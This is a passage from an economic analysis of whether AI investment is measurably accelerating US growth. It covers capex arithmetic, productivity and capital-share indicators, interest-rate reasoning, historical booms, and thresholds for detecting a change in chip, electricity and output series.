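Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, measured this effect for the first three quarters of 2025. They used investment in computers, related equipment and software, because the national accounts don't separate AI from other technology. The figures below are percentage points of annualised growth:

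| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth | Technology investment after imports | Consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6 | Almost 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third | 4.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Before subtracting imports, technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to US growth in the first quarter. Computer imports grew at an annualised rate of 236% that quarter, and many of the servers came from Mexico and Vietnam. Over the nine months, technology investment provided about 20% of US growth, a large share for a category that makes up about 4% of the economy. The share is still far smaller than in a popular claim at the time by the economist Jason Furman, that information equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of 2025.

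The size of the AI build-out relative to the economy also depends on what analysts count. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4% of US GDP, quoted earlier, covers AI data centres in the United States. The Wachters' figure for 2026 is 2.4%, but they divide the five companies' worldwide capex, including warehouses, by US GDP. Both figures include imports.

Using the finished data centres also adds to GDP, but only if someone buys the services they provide for final use. A consumer's chatbot subscription counts as consumption. If a carmaker buys the same subscription for its staff, the subscription counts as an input to making cars, and GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more. Renting computers to train a new model usually counts as investment in research, so even a failed model can raise GDP.

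Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment did. They calculate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. After running costs of about $0.2 million, it would pay for itself in under a year if it were always in use.

Company accounts suggest a slower return. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% to $46.0 billion. Google's more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), and Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Together, their annualised sales were about $157 billion higher than a year earlier. At that rate, the new sales would take nearly two years to equal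 the three companies' 2025 capex, which was $288 billion in the Wachters' figures, even before running costs. This comparison somewhat understates the return, because part of the capex went to search, advertising and warehouses. But Carpinelli and colleagues used published rental prices, and large customers usually negotiate discounts.

### What the spending would imply if companies are right

Wachter and Wachter infer productivity from investment. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return. If companies suddenly want far more computers, each computer must have become more productive, or the extra ones would not earn that return.

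In their model the best amount of AI capital rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity doubles, companies want twice as much capital. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If AI equipment lasts four years and this spending only replaced what wore out, they owned 4 × $155 billion, or $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested $2,452 billion, including the forecasts.
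3. If productivity rises by a factor m, that total has to cover one year of replacement at the old size, the expansion itself, and three years of replacement at the new size: 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m).
4. Setting this equal to 2,452 gives m ≈ 2.7.

The Wachters conclude that companies are behaving as if productivity in the AI sector had jumped 2.7-fold. The sector made up about 3.1% of the economy before the jump, so this would raise GDP by roughly 3.1% × (2.7 − 1), or about 5%.

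They then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a probability of 50%:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row follows from the investment data. The higher figures depend on the Wachters' assumption of a 50% probability for each jump, which they chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Even the scenario they call a singularity adds only about 7% a year over seven years, far short of explosive growth.

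The 2.7 is uncertain, partly because about 44% of the $2,452 billion is the estimate for 2027. If capex instead stayed at its 2026 level, the same formula would give 2.4. The assumed life of the equipment matters more, because half the total is for replacing old machines after the expansion. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its buildings between seven and forty. If everything lasted six years, the formula would give 2.3.

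The GDP figures probably overstate the effect in another way, because the companies build data centres around the world but the model compares their capital with the American economy alone. But the Wachters leave out smaller builders and assume that investments earn no extra profit. Allowing for either would raise the estimate.

The capacity implied by each scenario depends on the assumed cost per gigawatt. The Wachters use $12.5 billion, which puts the moderate scenario at 141 GW and the singularity scenario at about 1,020 GW. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the same money would buy 46 GW and 336 GW. The lower figure comes from an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and may be closer to what a gigawatt costs per year than to what it costs to build.

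### Can companies all be right?

The calculation depends on managers judging AI's productivity correctly. They know more than outsiders about customer demand and what unreleased models can do. But they could all make the same mistake, and the Wachters accept that the spending may be a bubble.

Each company could also be acting sensibly while the industry overbuilds. If five companies each expect to win half the market, they will build two and a half times what the market needs. The Wachters try to allow for this by repeating the calculation for each company. The implied jump ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so every company appears to expect a large gain. This doesn't remove the problem, because each company's expected gain could still include customers taken from the others. If Meta invests in AI to win advertisers from Google, the investment could pay off without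 the economy producing anything more.

Companies might also invest too little because managers are cautious or supply is short, and capex would then understate what managers expect. Microsoft, for example, would evidently have spent more in 2026 if its suppliers had delivered on time.

The Wachters' model assumes that investors will supply any amount of money at a required return of 15% a year, so a lack of money never stops a profitable project. That assumption has become less realistic since they published their paper in June. By October, three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow and their shareholders were selling shares. If money runs short, capex could slow sharply even if AI is as productive as managers believe.

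### A much lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, started from the work that AI can do rather than from what companies spend. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of each such task by about 15%:

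0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

Total factor productivity would therefore be only about 0.7% higher after a decade. The Wachters' moderate scenario is several times larger and arrives sooner.

The two results are more compatible than they look. Acemoglu took his figure for cost savings from early experiments with chatbots, and AI systems have improved greatly since. If companies used AI for all the affected tasks and the savings doubled, his formula would give 0.20 × 1 × 0.30, or 6%, about the same as the moderate scenario. His estimate also leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

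The 0.7% increase in US output that Acemoglu estimates would be worth a little over $200 billion a year. That could hardly justify spending over $1 trillion a year on equipment that wears out within a few years, especially as customers and workers would keep part of the benefit. If he is right, most of the current investment will lose money.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates could reveal what a much wider group of people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and may prefer to borrow. If many people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In the standard model, the real interest rate (after inflation) is:

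r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the real rate is 3% when expected growth is 2%, and 31% when expected growth is 30%.

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause explosive growth. They said rates should also rise if investors fear that AI will kill everyone, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. They concluded that investors expected neither outcome within about thirty years, because long-term real rates were low at the time. Anyone who expected AI to transform the world soon therefore had to believe that investors were wrong.

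Rates have since risen. The US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded around 1.5% when Chow and colleagues wrote, and the Wachters use a figure of 2.7% for 2026. But similar bonds yielded nearly 4% in 1999, so the current level is not unusual. Large government deficits and borrowing to build data centres also push rates up, whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful.

A more direct test is to look at how bond prices move when new AI models come out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) studied major releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means investors lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. This is evidence against the idea that each release convinced investors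 that explosive growth was approaching, though the sample is small and other news moved bonds in the same weeks.

Uncertainty also makes interest rates a weak signal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that everyone will be so rich in thirty years that an extra dollar is practically worthless. A 30-year bond is then valuable only in the other 70% of cases, so its price falls by 30%. Spread over thirty years, that raises its yield by just 1.2 percentage points:

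−ln(0.70) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.2% a year

This happens to equal the rise since early 2023, so the effect of a substantial chance of explosive growth would be easy to mistake for an ordinary change in the bond market.

The Wachters reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model. People who are unsure whether the next AI boom will come want some safe savings in case it doesn't, and their demand for safe bonds holds interest rates down. With moderate risk aversion (a value of 3), the safe real rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2% once AI dominates the economy, even though expected growth reaches about 7%. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises much more, from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The safe rate rises by almost two percentage points if risk aversion is 1, but by less than a tenth of a point if it is 6.

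Faster growth would also make US debt easier to repay, so lenders would demand less compensation for the risk of default. The Wachters estimate that this could offset another 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise. Government bond yields would then move by perhaps a quarter of a point, as they often do within a month.

### Railways, electricity and telecoms

British investors financed a railway boom in the 1840s. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. But construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached roughly 7% of national income, because companies had already started their lines and could demand further payments from shareholders. AI capex could likewise keep rising for a year or two after investors lose confidence.

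American railways grew for much longer, from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916. New lines carried paying traffic within a few years of construction. But GDP per person grew only 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or about 1.7% a year, and railways caused only part of that. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that without them, US output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower. Investors suffered repeated crashes, and by the mid-1890s railways with about a quarter of the country's track were bankrupt. The Wachters consider the railway boom the closest parallel to AI, and stress that the productivity gains were real even though owners eventually abandoned 63% of the track.

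Electricity had a much longer delay. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories had been built around a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The main gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Few wanted to scrap a working factory to do this. Electric motors provided half of factory power only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then surged.

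Investment in electricity preceded the surge in productivity by about forty years. The best-known losses came after the surge, when Samuel Insull's group of electricity companies collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small shareholders. Debt and the Depression contributed more to the collapse than any failure of electricity did.

In the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, investment was not a useful leading indicator of productivity growth. US productivity growth roughly doubled around 1995, to about 3% a year, several years before telecom investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Most of that improvement came from computers and the companies that used them, not from new fibre-optic cables, many of which lay unused for years. Telecom companies lost around $2 trillion of market value after 2000, and WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002, but productivity kept growing quickly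 until about 2004. A collapse in AI investment would therefore be poor evidence that AI wasn't raising output.

Investors in railways and cables owned assets that would still be usable if demand came late. But servers last about six years by Alphabet's estimate and four by the Wachters'. If AI took as long as electricity to raise productivity, companies would have to replace their servers at least six times before the gains arrived, although the buildings and grid connections would last much longer.

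## Tests on output, productivity and income shares

If AI is already making the economy more productive, the effect should show up in output, productivity and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tests for such changes in its Transformation Tracker, a set of 12 US series that it updates monthly. It chose "direct measures of economic impact rather than more leading, speculative indicators" because it expects AI's effects to show up in such measures eventually.

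This choice gives up most of the warning time, but it makes the measures much harder to dismiss, because a lasting rise in output per hour means the economy is producing more. Among the 12 series, however, interest rates and the share of computers in business equipment could both move before output does.

### Which signs the tracker keeps

The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and the ratio of capital to output because in theory it could move either way. It also drops productivity gains that the standard accounts miss, since those accounts lack the data. The Lab plans to fill this gap with its GDP-B project, which estimates how much people benefit from goods and services, including free ones.

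The Lab adds output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, two energy series and two measures of the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) also allows for the capital that people work with:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × growth in hours

Here α is capital's share of income. If output grows 3%, capital 4% and hours 0.5%, and α is 40%, labour productivity grows about 2.5% but TFP only 1.1%. The difference comes from each worker having more equipment. Heavy investment could therefore raise labour productivity while TFP growth stayed the same.

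### How the test works

Imagine a country where capital's share of income has crept upwards since 1997, reaching 38.0% in 2010 and 40.2% in 2019. The Lab's test would go as follows:

1. Convert the share to ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), so that no simulated value can exceed 100%. On this scale 38.0% becomes −0.49.
2. Fit a straight line to the data from 1997 to 2019, and estimate how long deviations from it tend to last. In this example the line rises by 0.01 a year.
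3. Simulate many alternative histories with the same trend and the same kind of deviations, then refit the line to each. This allows for the chance that the original line was slightly wrong.
4. Simulate the years after 2019 from each refitted line, but hold the trend flat at its 2010 level.
5. Compare the average of the latest year's data with the simulated averages.

If the simulated values have a standard deviation of 0.08 on the converted scale, the grades are:

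| Position among simulated values | Capital share in the example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile or lower | 36.4% or less | Contradictory |
| Between the 20th and 80th | 36.4–39.6% | Neutral |
| From the 80th to below the 95th | 39.6–41.2% | Mild |
| 95th percentile or higher | 41.2% or more | Strong |

If the share stayed on its old trend line, it would reach 41.8% in 2026 and get a strong grade, even though the trend had not changed since 1997. It would have crossed the threshold in 2023, coincidentally soon after ChatGPT appeared. If the Lab had extended the old trend line to 2026 instead of holding it at its 2010 level, the strong threshold would be 45.1% and the grade would be neutral.

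The Lab made this choice deliberately. It counts a series that had been falling as evidence only once the series has recovered from its decline, and it also counts a continuing upward trend as evidence. This is reasonable for judging how close an economy is to running mainly on capital, since a slow trend could eventually get there, but it makes for a poor test of whether AI has changed anything.

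The test will also give some false alarms. Even a series without a trend has a 20% chance of a mild or strong grade, including a 5% chance of a strong one. Among 12 independent series, the chance of at least one strong grade would be:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

### The grades in July 2026

| Indicator | Grade | The Lab's description |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
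| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Real interest rates, 10-year | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively |
| Capital share | Strong | Historical upward trend continues |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly decreasing |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest industry | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier maximum |
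| Computers and similar equipment, share of all business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software, share of software and research | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic |
| Software and research, share of business assets | Strong | Historical upward trend continues |
| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slight uptick |

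The Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Six grades were mild or strong, more than the two or three that chance alone would produce, but the series are not independent. Software, for example, affects several of them. Both strong grades went to series that were continuing an old upward trend, where the decision to hold the trend at its 2010 level matters most.

A very small movement in an indicator can change its grade. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) graded seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong as of May. The grade for real interest rates then changed from neutral to mild, although the Lab's description of them stayed the same.

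The Lab measures computers' share of business equipment at current prices, so price changes can move it. The share fell from 2000 to 2015 even though computers became far more powerful, partly because they also became cheaper. Memory prices have risen recently, so part of the share's recovery may reflect more expensive equipment.

### Capital's share was already rising

Workers in the US nonfarm business sector received 53.0% of its output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The rest went to owners of capital as profits, interest and rent. This looks like what growth models predict, but labour's share has been falling for a long time. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* found that it averaged three percentage points less in 2010–2017 than in 1947–2000.

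*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats the economist Matthew Rognlie's caution that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income comes from housing and markups (the amounts companies charge above their costs) rather than from productive machines. The 53.0% figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes the rental value of owner-occupied homes, so markups are the more relevant concern here.

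Inflation may also explain part of the latest fall in labour's share. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.1% while hourly pay rose only 1.0% after inflation. If companies' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, this difference would lower labour's share by about 0.6 percentage points. Mutikani, in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, links the rising price pressures to the war with Iran. Wages often take time to catch up with prices, so some of the fall could reverse without any change in automation.

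The Lab expects capital's share of income to approach 100% in an AI-driven growth explosion. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the usual case for this overlooks a possibility: people may want some goods because a human provides them. Childcare, sport and religious services are plausible examples. If people spent much of their new wealth on these, labour could keep a substantial share even after machines could do every other job. A rising capital share is therefore weak evidence for explosive growth, and a stable one would not rule it out.

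### Following a dollar down the supply chain

A robot factory with no workers still depends on human work to make more robots if it buys parts from factories that employ people. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this by tracing each dollar spent on a product until all of it has reached either workers or owners of capital.

Suppose the factory sells a robot for $100. It pays $50 to the owners of its machines and buildings and spends $50 on parts. The parts makers and their suppliers do employ people:

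| Stage | Paid to workers | Paid to owners of capital | Spent on supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Parts makers | $20 | $15 | $15 |
| Materials suppliers | $7.50 | $7.50 | $0 |
| Total | $27.50 | $72.50 | |

The factory's own capital share is 100%, but the robot's network-adjusted share is only 72.5%.

Real supply chains also contain loops, since steelmakers use machines and machine makers use steel. An equation for each product takes account of them:

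n_i = k_i + Σ_j (a_ij × n_j)

Here n_i is the network-adjusted share for product i, k_i is the part of each dollar that its makers pay to capital, and a_ij is the part they spend on product j. Solving the equations for all products together gives every share.

If capital's share of the price of new machines is 100%, none of the price pays for human work at any stage of production, so owners can expand production by reinvesting their income without hiring, as in the AK model. If the share is 95%, each $100 of new machines still requires $5 of human work, which could become a bottleneck if companies couldn't find enough workers.

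*How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) uses similar arithmetic to show how supply chains affect growth. In its simplest case, one industry makes the final product and buys from a second, which uses only labour. If the final producer spends a share ℓ of its costs on labour and both industries improve at a rate γ, consumption grows at:

γ × (2 − ℓ)

When γ is 2% and ℓ is 60%, consumption grows 2.8% a year, because the final producer benefits both from its own improvements and from cheaper supplies. In a closed loop, where every producer spends a share ℓ on labour and the rest on the others' products, the same reasoning gives a growth rate of γ ÷ ℓ. With γ still at 2%, growth is 3.3% a year if labour accounts for 60% of costs and 40% if it accounts for 5%. Cutting labour's share by one percentage point therefore raises growth far more when the share is already small.

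The Lab tracks both the highest share in any industry and the share for electronics, because growth could accelerate in one part of the economy. If only machine-making were fully automated, a case Trammell and Korinek set aside, labour's overall share might barely reflect the acceleration, but the network-adjusted share for machinery would be close to 100%.

A high capital share doesn't prove that an industry can reproduce itself. In 2014, employees received only 22% of the income in US mining, where much of the rest pays for scarce deposits that nobody can manufacture. Industry shares can also change abruptly. In FRED's *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025), the capital share without the supply-chain adjustment fell from 21.7% in 1997 to 13.8% in 1999. The tracker covers the United States, so it could be slow to pick up an automated supply chain centred in Taiwan or China.

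Still, the two neutral grades are among the tracker's more useful results. The electronics share is flat or slightly falling, but it should be rising if chipmakers and their suppliers were close to producing without people.

### Productivity growth is higher than in the 2010s

US labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, well above the 2.8% that economists had expected. Output grew at an annualised 3.7% and hours worked at only 0.1%. But annualised rates magnify small movements. Output per hour rose 0.9% during the quarter, and a 0.25% error in the level of output would change the annualised rate by about one percentage point.

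The longer averages are steadier. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. If the faster rate continued for a decade, output per hour would end up about 7% higher than at the old rate. But growth has not accelerated since generative AI arrived. It was 2.2% in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which reproduces official figures, and the latest twelve-month rate is 2.1%.

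Productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025, the strongest of the year, attracted more attention than growth over the whole year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first estimated the quarter's growth at an annualised 4.9%. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* noted that this fitted a pattern of generally firm growth since late 2022, but warned against relying on a single quarter.

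In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the estimate to 5.2%. It had lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, while leaving output unchanged. Together with a strong fourth quarter, these revisions raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 has also risen, from 1.4% to 2.1%, because output was higher than first reported. A test that used only first estimates would have missed part of the improvement, though later revisions could lower the figures.

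### Was it AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026 and found that most companies still used AI lightly or not at all.

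The best evidence on the other side comes from individual industries. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that, since generative AI appeared, productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes a few AI-heavy industries where output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink.

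These findings can all be true. If information companies produced 6% of output and their productivity growth rose by five percentage points, national growth would rise by only 0.3 points, which is less than many revisions to the growth figures. Part of the sector's improvement may also come from AI developers themselves, which have very high sales per employee. Carollo and colleagues find that these developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Their productivity could raise the sector's figures even if their customers had become no more productive.

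Employment data add some support for an early effect of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the difference is smaller, with employment growing 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Young workers made up only 7.4% of employees in the sample. Even if all of them had been in the most exposed occupations, the gap of 5.8 percentage points between the two groups would have changed total employment by 0.4% a year.

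AI may not be the main cause of the gap either. The Lab cites a Danish study that found the same pattern by age, but the pattern was not linked to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

A modest effect would be hard to see in any case. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, include a scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Assume that productivity growth normally varies by about 1.25 points from year to year, that each year's variation is independent, and that the underlying rate without AI is known. The time needed for a change to reach twice the uncertainty in the average is then:

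Years = (2 × 1.25 ÷ extra growth)²

An extra half a percentage point of growth would take 25 years to detect, one point about six years, and two points less than two years. The tracker's neutral grades are therefore good evidence against a large acceleration, but they give almost no information about a small one.

Human Resources Director cites Goldman Sachs research suggesting that wider job losses from new technology tend not to happen until a recession. If companies delay cutting staff until then, output per hour could jump while total output is falling.

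### What GDP overstates and what it misses

Investment figures can overstate AI's importance to the economy. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* reports that Canadian purchases of computer equipment rose 28% in the first half of 2026. But about 75% of this equipment is imported, so most of the spending adds nothing to GDP.

GDP also counts all new equipment as output, even if it only replaces worn-out machines. Suppose a country installs $100 billion of servers every year and each lasts five years. After five years, each year's purchases only replace old servers. GDP still includes $100 billion of investment, less imports, while net domestic product, which subtracts wear and tear, includes no net investment. This difference is unusually important for AI because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than factories and roads.

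GDP misses some benefits too. Suppose a $20 monthly AI subscription does twice as much useful work a year later at the same price. A price index that fully accounted for the improvement would show the price falling by half and real consumption doubling, but one that ignored it would show no extra output. Free AI services have no sales to measure, although their providers add to GDP through advertising or investment.

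Companies also have to learn how to use AI. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo quoted by Global News, expects the main gains to come only after companies retrain staff and redesign their work. The national accounts count the hours employees spend on this as labour, but don't count most of the resulting knowledge as investment. Measured productivity can therefore look too low while companies are learning and too high later, when they use that knowledge.

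Eberly, Crouzet and Eisfeldt (2026) argue that companies can also copy intangible assets, such as software and know-how, in ways that the accounts don't record as capital. If the accounts include the extra output but not the copies, measured TFP rises even if production methods haven't improved.

Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, found evidence that official figures overstated productivity growth in industries that used a lot of earlier computer technology and electronics. Better measurement would therefore not necessarily reveal a hidden productivity boom. If an industry becomes more productive, its prices should fall and its customers should buy more, but in these industries prices and demand responded less than the official figures implied. Young estimates that the figures overstated growth by about 0.3 percentage points for every 1% of spending that went on such inputs. For an industry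 that spent 2% on them, the overstatement would be about 0.6 points, more than AI adds to national growth in the modest scenario for 2030.

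## Cross-checking the series and setting thresholds

None of these series is reliable enough on its own to establish an acceleration. But chip sales, data centres, electricity use and company spending all concern the same machines, so an analyst can use one series to estimate what another should be.

### From chips to electricity

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold so far equalled over 15 million H100s and would draw over 10 GW. If they ran at full power all year, they would use:

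10 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 88 TWh

That is 18% of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates all data centres used in 2025. The share is plausible, but only because two large errors roughly cancel. The 10 GW leaves out servers, networks and cooling, so it is too low. The calculation also treats every chip sold by December as if it had been running since January, which makes the result too high.

A newer estimate from Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data centre, and comes to about 30 GW for all chips sold by the end of 2025. At full load all year, that would be 263 TWh, over half of all data-centre electricity. A more realistic figure for 2025 takes three steps:

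1. Suppose the computing power of all chips sold tripled during the year, slightly less than the average of 3.3-fold a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since 2022, while AI hardware became about 40% more energy-efficient. The power needed then grew about 2.1-fold, from 14 GW to 30 GW.
2. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, those in operation needed about 17.4 GW on average over the year.
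3. At an average load of 70%, they used 17.4 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours, or about 107 TWh.

AI chips would then account for 22% of data-centre electricity. A load of 60% gives 91 TWh, and a load of 80% gives 122 TWh. The multiplier from chip power to total data-centre power matters about as much. Epoch AI elsewhere puts it at roughly two, which would lower the central estimate to 85 TWh.

The growth rates agree less well than the levels. By this method, AI's electricity use at least doubled in 2025, adding more than 50 TWh. All data centres together added 70 TWh, and the IEA estimates that use at AI-focused sites grew by only 50%. The growth rates may differ because many AI chips are in ordinary data centres, which the IEA wouldn't count as AI-focused, or because chips were taking longer and longer to start running. A long but constant delay would lower the estimated level without changing its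 growth rate.

If chip sales, site capacity and electricity use drift apart, the pattern helps to identify the cause:

| Cause | Site capacity | Electricity use | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Lags behind chip sales | Lags behind chip sales | Inventories and rental prices rise |
| Low utilisation | Keeps up with chip sales | Lags behind capacity | Rental prices fall |
| Missed sites | Appears to lag | Keeps up with chip sales | Power use grows where no site is listed |
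| Wrong conversion | Off by a constant factor | Off by a constant factor | The gap is there from the start |

Data errors can also cause a gap between series. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice in its data on chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Changelog* puts the error at around 1 million H100e, or 5% of the total. That equals less than three weeks of growth, but a correction of that size could still distort the growth rate for the quarter in which it appeared.

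### From dollars to chips

Spending provides another check. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala*, a page listing one researcher's work. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so spending on chips should have grown by:

2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68, or 68% a year plus inflation

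The five largest spenders raised their capex by 69% in 2025. The match with the other series is partly luck, since capex also pays for buildings and warehouses, but the match still makes a large error in either series less likely.

The forecast for 2026 fits less well. If capex grows 98% and the same share goes to chips, the computing power sold should grow almost threefold, but Epoch's sales data don't show this yet. If the main reason is that companies pay for land and buildings early, growth should rise towards threefold during 2027 as the buildings fill up. If the main reason is higher equipment prices, growth will stay near 2.5-fold.

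### How soon would an acceleration show?

Suppose the world's AI computing has been doubling every seven months and starts doubling every five. After m months, its level relative to the old trend is:

2^(m/5 − m/7)

| Months since the change | Level above the old trend |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13% |
| 6 | 27% |
| 9 | 43% |
| 12 | 61% |
| 15 | 81% |

Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chips extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With that much uncertainty, a 27% rise could easily be measurement error, and the change would be clear only after four quarters.

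Four quarters is probably too pessimistic, because much of the error is the same every quarter. If Epoch's assumed price for a chip is 10% too high, each quarter's count is too low by the same proportion and the growth rate is unaffected. Only errors that are new each quarter affect it. If these are about 10%, a comparison between two quarters has an error of about 14% (10% × √2). The acceleration would fall just short of twice that, 28%, after two quarters and exceed it in the third.

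The old trend is uncertain too. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* gives a 90% interval of six to eight months for the doubling time. If the true figure had been six months, a year of doubling every five months would put computing capacity only 32% above trend, not 61%. Allowing for this uncertainty, an acceleration from seven months to five would take three to five quarters to detect, plus a month or two for publication.

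The latest trend gives similar results. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If the doubling time fell to six months, sales would be 26% above trend after half a year. If it fell only to eight months, sales would take two years to get that far above trend.

The total number of chips would show the change much later than sales would. When sales are 26% above trend, the total is only about 5% above it. But quarterly sales vary more as one generation of chips replaces another, so a single high quarter isn't enough to establish a change.

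### Ten series and their thresholds

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any series. A reading counts as faster or slower if it differs from the trend by more than twice the expected error:

Threshold = trend ± 2 × error

For series that grow by a large factor, the trend is multiplied or divided by e^(2 × error) instead. The errors in the table combine measurement error with ordinary variation. Most are rough assumptions, which readers can replace if they have better estimates.

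| Series | Publisher, frequency and delay | Trend, per year | Error | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Epoch AI, quarterly, 1–2 months | 2.5-fold | 14% | Above 3.3-fold | Below 1.9-fold |
| Record IT power at one site | Epoch AI, irregular, about 3 months | 2.3-fold | 37% | Above 11-fold in two years | Below 2.5-fold in two years |
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Company accounts, quarterly, 5 weeks | +84% | 10% | Above +125% | Below +50% |
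| Cloud sales of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Company accounts, quarterly, 5 weeks | +55% | 10% | Above +89% | Below +27% |
| Power used by large consumers in Texas | ERCOT, monthly, about a month | +9% | 10% | Above +33% | Below −11% |
| Data-centre electricity, world | IEA, yearly, about 4 months | +17% | 4 points | Above +25% | Below +9% |
| Electricity use, United States | EIA, monthly, about 2 months | +2% | 1.5 points | Above +5% | Below −1% |
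| Industrial robots in use, world | International Federation of Robotics, yearly, about 9 months | +12% | 4 points | Above +20% | Below +4% |
| Output per hour, United States | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly, 1–2 months | +2.1% | 1.25 points | Above +4.6% | Below −0.4% |
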